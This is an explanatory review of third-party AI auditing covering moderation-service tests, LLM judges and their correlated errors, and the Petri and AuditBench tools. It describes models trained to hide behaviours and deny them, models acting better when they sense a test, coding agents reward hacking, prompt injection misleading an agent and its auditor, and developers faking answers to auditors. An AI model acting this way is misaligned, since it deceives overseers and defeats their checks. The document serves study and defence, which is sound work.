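A good score may not reveal whether the company had a sensible reason to build the system or asked its users what they needed. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose a process that covers these questions too. The assessor collects data, code, models and documents, and interviews people in six roles, from the leaders responsible for the system to the people affected by its decisions. The assessor then uses a detailed rubric to grade both the work and its results at each stage, on a scale from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading". The system as a whole also gets one of four grades, and it gets the lowest if the company gives the assessor inadequate access.

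Kim and colleagues tried the process on two systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents, described to them by four employees of a large private firm that had already abandoned it. The firm's leaders had pushed for the tool partly to show that they were doing something with AI, and one employee described it as "building something that no one was asking for". Testing the model's accuracy would not have revealed this. The second was a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, and a user there said there was no way to learn how the model affected people.

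Kim and colleagues applied the rubric in both trials, but they relied on interviews and did not collect data, performance results or documents from either system. They also asked six experts for their opinions, and one could not imagine any organisation he or she had worked for submitting to outside assurance. A research centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance services, helped fund the work.

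Companies can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews, among other things. A certificate means that a certification body examined the management system in the part of the organisation covered and found that it met the standard. It does not give any product's error rate or show that a particular model is fair, so a certified vendor could still sell a filter that misses half of all hate speech. Kim and colleagues group the standard with guidance that organisations use mainly to govern themselves.

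Buyers often can't find out how well the toolkit itself works. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which about two-thirds of responsible-AI tools came with no evidence that they were usable or effective. Kaye and Dixon found that documentation varied widely, and they want every publisher to state its test results and when people should and should not use the tool.

### Testing moderation services with five million queries

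A customer of a moderation service sends it text and gets back scores for categories such as hate or threats. The customer decides how high a score must be to trigger action, and whether the platform then deletes the post, hides it or passes it to a human moderator. This makes it hard to assign blame for a mistake, because the vendor and the customer can each point to the other's part in the decision.

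In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five content-moderation services without the vendors' help. Between March and August 2024, they sent more than five million queries to Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's Moderation API and Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw. Perspective alone was handling 500 million requests a day in 2021. The vendors had disclosed little about their models. Four of the five did not give the model's type, and three did not give its date.

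The researchers used four public collections of text that people had already labelled as hateful or not. Two of them show how much the choice of test matters. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments with open hostility, while ToxiGen contains short, partly machine-written statements. Much of ToxiGen's hate speech is implicit, meaning it demeans a group without slurs or threats.

| Service | Civil Comments: harmless text flagged | Civil Comments: hateful text missed | ToxiGen: harmless text flagged | ToxiGen: hateful text missed |
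|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

Amazon's service missed 8% of the hateful text in one collection and 52% in the other, so a vendor could truthfully quote either figure. Google's service missed almost none of the hateful text in Civil Comments, but only because it also flagged more than half of the harmless comments.

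The reported 33% miss rate for OpenAI's service on ToxiGen may be wrong. Each collection contained equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, so a service's overall accuracy should be 100% minus the average of its two error rates. This formula holds for the other four services on ToxiGen. Hartmann and colleagues give OpenAI's accuracy as 70.3%, which would mean it missed about 54% of the hateful text. If so, OpenAI's service was no better than Amazon's at catching implicit hate.

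Some of the errors come from the threshold. Given one hateful and one harmless text from ToxiGen, Perspective would score the hateful one higher about 83% of the time, but it missed three-quarters of the hateful texts at the threshold used in the test. A customer could catch more hateful texts by lowering the threshold, but would also flag more harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that vendors give customers better guidance on choosing a threshold.

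### Errors by group

The services made more mistakes on text about some groups than others. In the worst case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Only half of the 400 were hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless ones. Overall, the services were most accurate on text about women. They often missed hateful text about disabled people and tended to flag harmless text about Black and LGBTQIA+ people.

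Such differences could arise because the texts about one group are harder to judge. The researchers therefore compared the scores of sentences that differed only in the word for the group, using about 25,700 pairs of artificial sentences and 9,200 pairs based on real posts. Words for most minority groups raised the hate score compared with words for the majority group, though often only slightly. "Gay" had one of the larger effects, raising the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for Latino people often lowered it slightly. OpenAI's service appeared to be the least biased.

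Hartmann and colleagues also used SHAP to find out which words caused the errors, replacing words with a placeholder and measuring how the score changed. This took more than a million queries. Text with placeholders looks unnatural, so a vendor could in principle detect it and answer differently, as the cheating models did. Nothing suggests that any vendor did, and the SHAP results agree with those from the word swaps, which used ordinary sentences. Names of groups made the services more likely to label harmless text as hate, while pleasant words such as "lucky" and "health" made them more likely to let hateful text pass. The services therefore flagged people who were describing discrimination, arguing against hate or reclaiming a slur, and missed insults that named no group.

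These error rates depend on the labels in the datasets, and people disagree about what counts as hate speech. Two of the researchers read about 2,000 of the errors. Depending on the service, they judged that 2% to 13% of the supposed false alarms were hateful and that 7% to 12% of the supposed misses were not. They were unsure about many others. These disagreements with the labels are too few to explain the largest gaps between services, but small gaps may not reflect real differences in accuracy.

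### Why most flags can be wrong

Half of the texts in these tests were hateful. On most platforms the share is far lower, and this changes what a flag means. Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, and 1% of posts are harmful. Out of 10,000 posts:

- 100 are harmful, and the filter flags 95 of them;
- 9,900 are harmless, and the filter flags 198 of them;
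- the filter flags 293 posts in total, of which 95, or about 32%, are harmful.

Two out of three flags are wrong, although the filter makes few mistakes about either kind of post. In general, if *h* is the share of posts that are harmful:

share of flags that are correct = (catch rate × *h*) ÷ (catch rate × *h* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *h*))

If 10% of posts were harmful, the same filter's flags would be correct 84% of the time. Amazon's service had the best overall accuracy on Civil Comments, where about 92% of its flags were correct. With the same error rates, only about 11% of its flags would be correct on a platform where 1% of posts are hateful.

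A customer therefore can't tell how many flags will be wrong just from a vendor's claim to catch 95% of harmful posts. The customer also needs the false-alarm rate and the share of harmful posts on its own platform. It can check the flags by having people read a sample of them, but checking for misses is much harder. In the example, only five harmful posts remain among the 9,707 that the filter let through, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain, on average, about half of one. Outsiders usually can't do either check because they don't have the platform's posts. Jigsaw advises customers not to leave decisions entirely to Perspective, since models make mistakes. That advice matters most on platforms where harmful posts are rare, but they also have to pay people to read the most false alarms per harmful post found.

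### Newer tests and changing services

Hartmann and colleagues tested only English text. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) covers Southeast Asian languages and cultures. It evaluates commercial filters, including Azure AI Content Safety, Google Model Armor, OpenAI Moderation and LakeraGuard, as well as general language models used as filters.

Comparing these products is difficult because they report results on different scales. OpenAI gives a continuous score from 0 to 1, Azure a whole number from 0 to 7, and Google a whole number from 0 to 3. LakeraGuard uses five verbal levels, from "confident" to "unlikely". *SEA-SafeguardBench* converts them all to a scale from 0 to 1 with roughly even steps, which is reasonable but arbitrary. LakeraGuard's middle level, "likely", becomes 0.5, so it counts as a flag if the tester's threshold is "0.5 or more" but not if it is "more than 0.5". That choice could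 considerably change the measured error rates without any change in the product.

The products change, and customers may not know when. Hartmann and colleagues ran their main tests twice in 2024, a few months apart, and got consistent results, but they warn that performance may shift later. If a vendor replaces the model that produces a score, a platform's carefully chosen threshold may suddenly remove far more or far fewer posts. Without a version number, an outsider's simplest check is to repeat the test, although researchers are developing ways to detect a swapped model directly. Repeating a test can be slow. Perspective accepted one query a second, and the SHAP analysis of Perspective and Microsoft's service took two weeks of continuous requests.

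### Permission to test

Researchers also risk losing their access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examines the terms of service of leading generative AI companies, some of which also sell moderation services. The terms forbid users to seek out harmful outputs, which anyone testing a safeguard has to do. Companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Longpre and colleagues say, based on informal discussions with others in the field, that fear of suspension or a lawsuit leads researchers to choose safer topics and share findings only with close contacts.

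"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would protect researchers from losing their accounts. It could do this by letting trusted universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance, or by giving suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Computer security has a precedent. In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research.

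One objection to protecting researchers is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon sends much the same prompts as someone checking whether a model will refuse, and a company may need to act before it knows which one it is dealing with. Longpre and colleagues answer that approval by a university or non-profit would separate the two, and that protection would depend on following the reporting rules. This seems adequate for most research on bias or hate speech, but less convincing for the most dangerous topics, where a company might reasonably insist on supervised testing.

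Advance approval also creates problems for researchers. Longpre and colleagues criticise companies' existing access programmes for favouring people with connections, and universities could favour their own staff in the same way. A company that knows which accounts belong to testers could also treat those accounts differently from ordinary customers' accounts. Auditors whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed had a similar worry about having to explain their plans to a company before getting data. A right to appeal avoids this because researchers can use ordinary accounts and reveal their purpose only after a suspension, but their work then stops until the company decides.

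Both commitments would be voluntary, and neither would require a company to disclose anything about its models. Longpre and colleagues note that researchers also need continued access to a fixed version of a model, because otherwise they cannot tell whether a different result comes from their method or from an update to the model.

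## AI models used as auditors of other AI models

An LLM judge is a language model that grades the output of another model. Companies use LLM judges because AI systems produce far more text than people can read. A moderation service returns a score for each text without a reason, while an LLM judge can explain its verdict and read much longer material, such as the full record of an AI agent's work on a program. But the judge is often a closed model too, and it may miss the same faults as the model it grades.

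### How a judge reaches a verdict

The person running the check gives the judge a transcript of what the audited system did, with instructions on what to look for and how to score it. The judge returns a verdict and, usually, written reasons.

Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, tested how consistent an AI judge's verdicts and reasons are. Shergadwala, who works for Workday, simulated two applications that a personnel department might use. One turned feedback on an employee into a performance review, and the other turned a work history into a "career vision statement". A language model broke each application's instructions into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the review had at most 200 words and whether its tone was constructive, and human experts checked the questions. The judge then read the application's output and gave a justification and an answer for each question.

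Four judge models assessed the same material many times, and their yes-or-no answers agreed in more than 99% of cases. Their justifications agreed much less. Shergadwala extracted the key part of each justification, such as the word count or the quoted phrase, and measured the share of runs that gave the most common version. That share was above 90% for questions about whether the output contained particular items, 35% to 83% for subjective questions, and as low as about 19% for some questions that required counting.

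A judge might count 155 words in one run and 162 in the next, and correctly answer both times that the review is under the limit. The measure is strict, since it treats 155 and 156 as different reasons. Unstable counts matter more when a text is close to the limit, or when an auditor presents the judge's reasons as evidence. The 99% agreement also does not show that the answers were right, because a judge with a fixed bias makes the same mistake every time. Shergadwala advises auditors to use ordinary code for anything that code can check, and to keep LLM judges for questions of meaning.

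Shergadwala left out conditional rules such as "if the employee is eligible, mention promotion". When the output doesn't mention promotion, a judge that sees only the output cannot determine whether the employee was ineligible or the application ignored the rule. More runs or a better model would not solve this, because the judge would still have no information about the employee's eligibility.

### Agents that collect their own evidence

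An auditing agent looks for evidence instead of grading a transcript that someone has prepared. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, built one to find faults in benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI models. It runs on Claude, Anthropic's closed model, and works in three steps:

- It downloads the benchmark's files and lists the instructions, software environment and grading tests for each task in a standard format.
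- It reads those files and looks for faults. In a typical one, the instructions say only "sort the records", but the test accepts just one particular order.
- It reports each fault with a severity grade, an explanation, a suggested fix and the location of the files that support the claim.

The reports include file locations, so a person can check them more easily than a judge's general explanation. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and in 42.2% of the tasks from safety benchmarks. People have checked only a small part of these findings.

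### When the auditor shares the fault

An AI auditor is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the system it audits. In a common-cause failure, both miss the same fault because they share a component, such as the underlying model. If a hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads a purchasing agent to ignore a suspicious invoice, it may well lead an auditing agent built on the same model to ignore the invoice too.

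If each of two AI systems misses a fault with probability *p*, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then:

chance that both miss = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

A correlation of 0 means the two systems' misses are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means they always miss the same faults. If each system misses 20% of faults and the misses are unrelated, they both miss the same 4% of faults (0.2 × 0.2). With a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 12% (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8). The auditor then catches only 40% of the faults that the first system missed, compared with 80% if the misses were unrelated.

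When both models are closed, outsiders have little basis for guessing how correlated the models' mistakes are. They usually can't find out whether the two companies trained on the same data, or whether one trained its model on the other's outputs. An audit product may also run on another company's model without naming it. Outsiders can still estimate the correlation by testing both models on many cases with known answers and comparing their mistakes.

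Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. If *n* judges have the same correlation *r* with one another, they are worth this many independent judges:

effective number of judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two. Even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1 ÷ *r*, or about 2.3 independent judges.

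### Nine judges worth about two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured these correlations for nine models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In the main experiment, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had already answered the same question, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

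The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, making the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model at 71.8%, but it would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, whereas independent judges would have been wrong in about 0.02%.

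Kohli got similar results on two other sets of language questions. On RewardBench, where a judge chooses the better of two answers, the correlation between judges was 0.44, which made the nine judges worth only 1.99 independent judges. The best single judge was right 95.5% of the time and the panel 92.7%. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly helped. An auditor could do better by using only the best judge, but would need cases with known answers to identify it.

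Choosing judges from different companies lowered the correlation only slightly, from about 0.44 for two models from the same company to an average of 0.39 for two from different companies. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation.

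Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions, since the majority of 100 people isn't always right. Kohli checked this by looking only at questions on which at least 80% of the people agreed, and the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones. People also tend to make mistakes on the same hard questions, but to a lesser degree. Simulated panels of ten human answers were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. It is more uncertain whether these figures apply to auditing, because classifying sentences is much simpler than finding misconduct in a long transcript, and companies have released newer models since Kohli's tests.

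### Grading independence

New York's hiring law treats an auditor as either independent or not, based only on the auditor's role and financial interests. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes three separate grades, each from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What it shares with the audited system | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
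|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, instructions, filters and hosting | The audited system, which writes its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, filters or hosting, with a different version of the model | The operator or the model's provider, who control the logs |
| 2 | An outside firm paid by the audited company | At most a cloud host; the model and tools come from another vendor | The provider, but only by inventing records before anyone has sealed them |
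| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component, and ordinary code settles the key checks | Nobody, unless they defeat the hardware that attests which program ran |

The lowest of the three grades becomes the grade of the whole audit. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator gets 0 if it runs the audited company's own model on that company's self-reported records. If either the auditor or the audited company won't disclose which model it uses, the auditor can get at most 1 for what it has in common with the company. A buyer who doesn't know what two systems have in common has no grounds for assuming that they fail independently, so this limit applies even though vendors may object that it punishes them for protecting a trade secret.

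Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how much different kinds of audit would find. In one case, a company's AI agent misses a fault, and an internal team checks its work with a second agent from the same model family. The team reports 5.9% of the missed faults of the kinds it could in principle detect. This figure comes from a mathematical model with assumed parameters, not from observing any audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that:

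- each agent misses 10% of faults;
- 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause that it shares with the first;
- the team reports 60% of the faults that the second agent finds.

Under these assumptions, the second agent finds 9.9% of the faults that the first missed. The team reports 60% of those, or 5.9% of the faults that the first missed. When Ghanem and Al-Bander tried other values for the last two assumptions, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The team finds no faults that involve someone rewriting the logs, because it has no other record to compare the logs with.

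In the same calculation, an outside firm that uses the audited company's model family reports 8.9% of the faults it is worst at finding, while an internal team that uses different technology and tamper-proof records reports 51.6%. This ranking depends heavily on the assumed harm from sharing a model. Ghanem and Al-Bander took their estimate for auditors that use another vendor's model from Kohli's panel, and they acknowledge that those judges were not conducting audits. The calculation is a good reason to measure the correlation in real audits, but not to replace outside auditors with internal teams.

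Using the lowest grade as the overall grade also hides large differences between audits. In the model, audits with an overall grade of 1 find anywhere from none to 51.6% of the faults they are worst at finding. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades.

### Checking a judge against people

The most direct way to check a judge is to have people label a sample of the same material. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, compared a judge with human raters on 73 responses. The raters labeled nine sycophantic. The judge flagged six of those nine and none of the others, so its labels matched theirs on 70 of the 73.

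That is 96% agreement, but a judge that never flagged anything would have reached 88%. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa to allow for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judge's kappa was 0.78, which researchers conventionally call "substantial", but the judge missed three of the nine sycophantic responses. With so few, the true miss rate could be much higher or lower than a third. The raters were also not independent of the author.

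A sample used to check an AI judge should include hard cases. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect the norms of research integrity, had three people label 1,000 responses to prompts with five different framings. Two LLM judges agreed with each other on 96.3% of the wider set of responses. Both the people and the judges had the most trouble with responses to "covert" prompts. An auditor who checked a judge only on openly improper requests would probably overestimate how well it handles disguised ones.

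### Using a second model family

Auditors can also have models from other companies grade the same material. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a tool that looks for faults in benchmarks and uses a judge to decide whether each finding matches a fault experts already know about. The researchers repeated 247 of these comparisons with models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each pair of models agreed on 79% to 88% of them.

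The tool's measured success depended on which model judged it. Google's model counted 20 of 24 known faults as found exactly, OpenAI's counted 19 and Anthropic's counted 17, so a vendor could report a detection rate of 83% or 71% for the same work. The researchers also checked by hand the exact matches behind their main result and found no mistakes. Without this check, agreement between the judges would have been weaker evidence, because Kohli found that models from different companies often make the same error.

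### Planting faults

In a planted-fault test, researchers put known flaws into systems and count how many an audit tool finds. In an earlier version, teams of people searched one model for a hidden objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide 56 models for testing audit tools. They trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country, and to deny it when asked.

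An auditing agent's success varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour it was looking for. Models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and training models further not to confess made them harder to audit. A vendor's detection rate on planted faults may therefore be a poor guide to how well its tool detects faults that arise by accident. The tester also has to run the tool on models without planted faults to check for false alarms, because a tool that flagged every model would catch every planted fault.

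Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, planted failures in AI coding sessions instead of in models. The failures included exposed passwords, leaked personal data and unwanted deletions. Sixteen models then graded the severity of 2,904 sessions from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to grade more severely than Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models. As with moderation scores, switching models could therefore change how many sessions reach a company's threshold for alerting its staff.

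Testers can check an auditing agent against real faults that other people have found, instead of artificial ones. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark for coding agents, had prepared corrections for 21 faults without seeing the results from Wang and colleagues' auditing agent. The agent found 14 of these faults exactly, or 17 counting partial matches. Of its 24 findings on the corrected tasks, 58% matched a correction exactly and 71% matched at least partly. Some of the unmatched findings may be real faults that the maintainers missed, since nobody has a complete list. The result suggests that the agent is useful for finding problems, but that people should confirm its reports before relying on the total of 25.7%.

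Wang and colleagues released their code and all the findings, so other researchers can examine individual reports or repeat the work with a different model. Open release lets people other than a tool's developers check whether it is accurate, though release alone does not show that it is.

### Petri, an open auditing tool

Petri is an open-source tool for finding deception, sycophancy and other worrying behaviour in language models. Anthropic first released it in October 2025. In May 2026, the company released version 3.0 and transferred development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that works on AI evaluation (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

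Petri uses three models: an auditor, a target and a judge. The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, describes an audit as follows:

1. The user chooses a "seed", a short description of a situation to test. Petri comes with more than 170, including one about sycophancy towards someone having a manic episode.
2. The auditor model invents a user, writes the target's background instructions and simulates any tools the target tries to use. It holds a conversation of up to 30 turns with the target, and can return to an earlier point to try a different approach if the target resists.
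3. The judge model reads the transcript and gives scores from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, with reasons that cite particular messages.

Anyone can read the seeds and the scoring instructions, change them and run the audit again. Anthropic said the transfer would keep Petri independent of any AI lab, so that people would see its results as neutral. The transfer changes who controls the software, but an audit's independence also depends on who runs it and which models they choose. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The example commands in the documentation use Claude models as the auditor and judge, and an OpenAI model as the target. Someone who followed the example but tested a Claude model would have Claude models in all three roles.

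In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), a Claude model and an OpenAI model each audited every target on 181 seeds. Three judge models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored the 362 transcripts for each target, giving 1,086 sets of scores. Using three judges is better than relying on one, but if their errors were as correlated as those in Kohli's main experiment, they would be worth only about 1.7 independent judges. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got the best results, and Claude Opus 4.5 was also one of the judges. That doesn't show that the results were biased, but comparing the three judges' scores for Claude Opus 4.5 would help readers check.

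Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many seeds could provoke a given behaviour. Models that recognise a test may behave better than usual. More realistic seeds and a filter for implausible messages cut the rate at which Claude models mentioned being tested by a median of 47%, but this measure misses models that recognise a test without mentioning it. An add-on described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* tests a model inside the coding software that customers use, with its real instructions and tools. This makes the test more realistic and reduces the risk of auditing a configuration that differs from the one in use.

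### How much Petri's results depend on the set-up

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested Petri from outside to see whether extra information would make the auditor more effective. They used two auditor models and two target models, and usually ran 20 audits for each combination. One behaviour they studied was reward hacking, which here meant a coding agent using an improper workaround to "complete" an impossible task.

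The same target's scores depended heavily on what the auditor was given. When the auditor could read transcripts of the target's earlier attempts at a similar benchmark, the average score for reward hacking rose in all four combinations, in one of them from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving the auditor only the abstract of the benchmark's paper produced most of this increase, so the description of the cheating apparently helped the auditor more than the examples did. Giving it a real codebase to make the scenario more realistic lowered the score in two combinations, in one of them from 4.8 to 1.3.

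Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on the other two behaviours, sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions. The increase from the transcripts also disappeared when they framed the reward-hacking test differently. A low Petri score may therefore mean that the target behaves well, or that the auditor did not find a situation that brings out the bad behaviour. A company that tried several set-ups could publish only the most favourable score, so a published result should include the full configuration and a list of the other set-ups the company tried.

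The researchers also had trouble with closed models. They had planned to use Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, but it refused so often that they replaced it with three open models, GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K3. The three agreed only moderately, scoring 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In the tests of harmful compliance, OpenAI's safeguards blocked the auditor GPT-5.6 Sol as a possible cybersecurity risk, except when it had the codebase, so the researchers had to exclude its results for that behaviour from their analysis.

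### What a closed judge keeps hidden

Petri's code is open, but a user who chooses a closed judge cannot examine the model that produces the scores. Outsiders can read the scoring instructions, but they cannot find out how the judge's owner trained it to interpret words such as "deception", or whether its training data included Petri's public seeds. They can compare the judge's written reasons with the transcript, but not with the internal computation that produced the score. If the owner changes or withdraws the model, nobody else can repeat an old audit exactly.

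An open-weight judge, whose weights anyone can download, solves some of these problems. Researchers can keep a copy, inspect its activations and run it without another company's filters. However, its developer may still keep the training data secret, and it may make the same mistakes as a closed model. Kohli's panel included several open-weight models, and their errors also correlated with those of the other models.

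AI companies also use language models to monitor their own agents, and outsiders usually can't read even those monitors' instructions. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses. Anthropic has since fixed some of them, and none severely undermined the main claims in the company's risk report.

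## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for rigorous audits, but companies are reluctant to give more. Researchers have begun to measure how much deeper access improves an audit, and whether extra queries or computing power can substitute for it. They have also studied how a company could mislead an auditor, and how the auditor might notice.

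### The case for deeper access

Black-box auditors cannot try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter. According to Casper and colleagues, they are likely to miss failures that the usual tests do not cover. An auditor with the model's weights can search more systematically by calculating gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the output. A program can follow the gradients towards an input that makes the model fail. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by doing this on an open model, then sending the same text to the closed model. These attacks support the case for white-box access, but they also suggest that auditors can sometimes get part of the benefit without the closed model's weights.

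An auditor with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, often on only a few examples. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a little fine-tuning can undo that training. By fine-tuning the model, an auditor can find out what it might do if someone stole it or if the company let customers fine-tune it. Casper and colleagues add that a weak audit can do harm by giving regulators and the public false confidence.

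Companies object that deeper access could expose trade secrets and personal data. While lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. They propose restricted interfaces. In one version, auditors would write their tests using a mock model and mock data, and the company would then run the tests on the real ones. They concede that nobody has yet worked out how to make such an interface comprehensive, flexible and secure all at once.

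Casper and colleagues base their argument on a survey of techniques, which establishes that deeper access makes more kinds of test possible. The survey doesn't measure how much more accurate a particular audit becomes with deeper access, or whether an auditor with only black-box access could get equally good results by sending more queries.

### Access, queries and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied three resources and measured how well an audit worked with each combination:

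- Access is how much of the model's working the auditor receives. It ranges from the final answer alone, through the model's numerical confidence in that answer, to the activations of its hidden layers, the successive stages of its computation.
- Data is the number of queries.
- Compute is the size of the auditor's own analysis program, which they call a probe.

The probe is a small neural network trained on labelled examples. To detect lies, for instance, the researchers train it on conversations that people have labelled as honest or dishonest, then score it on new conversations. Goyal and colleagues trained probes for every combination of the three resources and repeated each combination 64 times.

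They then drew level curves, which, like contour lines on a map, connect points of equal value, here the combinations of queries and model access that give the same accuracy. If an auditor with 200 queries and access to a hidden layer does as well as one with 3,000 queries and no such access, both points lie on the same curve, and a company could offer more queries instead of deeper access. If a curve runs parallel to the query axis, extra queries don't improve accuracy, so they can't replace deeper access.

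Query access also poses risks to companies. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used ordinary customer access to work out characteristics of closed models, extract their training data and train models that imitate them.

### Fairness gaps

In the first task, the auditor had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between two groups in the share that receives a positive decision. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, pushing some towards larger gaps and others towards smaller ones. They trained the probes on 1,155 of these and tested them on 253 others.

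Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Enlarging the probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and deeper access reduced it by only 1 to 3. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's decisions, so an auditor who can read the decisions already has the right kind of information and mainly needs more of it.

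The standard formula for sampling error shows how much more. If an auditor sends *n* queries for each group, and the groups' selection rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the 95% margin of error on the gap is:

margin = 1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* )

With selection rates near 50%, 100 queries per group give a margin of error of about ±14 percentage points. Reducing it to about ±1.4 points takes 10,000 queries per group, a hundred times as many.

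Suppose a hiring tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule. But the measured gap of 8 percentage points is consistent with a true gap anywhere from 22 points in favour of men to 6 points in favour of women. To narrow that range, the auditor would need to run the tool on more applicants, because reading its weights alone would not be enough.

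### Manipulated answers

In the second task, the developer sometimes cheated by returning the model's response to a different input. For example, a company asked about a woman's application might return the model's response to a similar application from a man. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers and gave the probes a mixture of honest and swapped responses. To make the swaps hard to spot, they took each swapped response from a similar input on which the model reached the opposite decision with about the same confidence.

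They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probes that received only the final decision scored about 0.50, however many queries or parameters they had. On average, the model's confidence added 0.08 to the score, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05.

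Together these raise the average score to about 0.69, which is far from reliable. The average includes probes trained on a single query per classifier, which barely beat guessing. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per classifier. Access mattered most in this task because a swapped decision looks normal, so an auditor can catch the swap only from signs that the response does not belong to the input.

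The results also depend on how carefully the developer cheats. Goyal and colleagues tried a cruder method that took the nearest input with the opposite decision and ignored confidence. The model's confidence on these inputs was unusually low, so a probe that received it could detect the swaps almost perfectly. A more sophisticated developer might also fabricate the internal activations. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing one answer, but they did not test it, because the activations in their experiment were always genuine, even when they belonged to the wrong input.

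### Lies told by language models

The third task used four open-weight language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. In the training conversations, a user asked whether a simple statement was true, such as "Bishkek is a city". Instructions withheld from the probe told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly.

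The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probes.

| What the auditor receives | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

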